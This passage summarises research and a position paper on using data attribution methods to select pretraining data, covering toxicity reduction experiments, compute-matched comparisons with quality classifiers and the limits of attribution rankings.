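Choosing whole documents can be too coarse. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes how Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents before training reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had not separated toxic passages from common function words and isolated rude words in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalized dense clusters of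 high-scoring tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level without much loss of fluency.

In the same position paper, Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. Developers should compare it with ways of choosing data that need less computation, such as a quality classifier, and give every method the same total computation, including what is used to compute the scores. The pipeline behind *Capability Provenance in Language Models* used about 37,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at $2 an hour. A developer could use the same computation to train for longer or test different data mixtures.

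The paper also argues that a ranking of documents has limited use by itself because it describes a past training run. A document's usefulness can change during training, falling after the model has learned from it or rising once the model becomes able to learn from it. A general property, such as a kind of dialogue that improves social reasoning, could guide the choice of new documents without requiring more gradient computations. The paper has no experiments of its own, but it says its position would be refuted if criteria found through attribution failed to beat less compute-intensive selectors on a new corpus when both used the same total compute.

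*Follow the Gradient* comes close to such a test, since it compares gradients with an AI judge and retrains the models. But it removes the same share of examples with each method instead of giving each method the same amount of computation, and it concerns fine-tuning data. The proposed standard also measures how useful a score is, not how accurately it identifies the examples that influenced the model. A score could lead to better training data for the wrong reason. A method could also do worse than a classifier that needs little computation and still give the best available estimate of whose writing influenced an answer, which is what matters for credit or payment.
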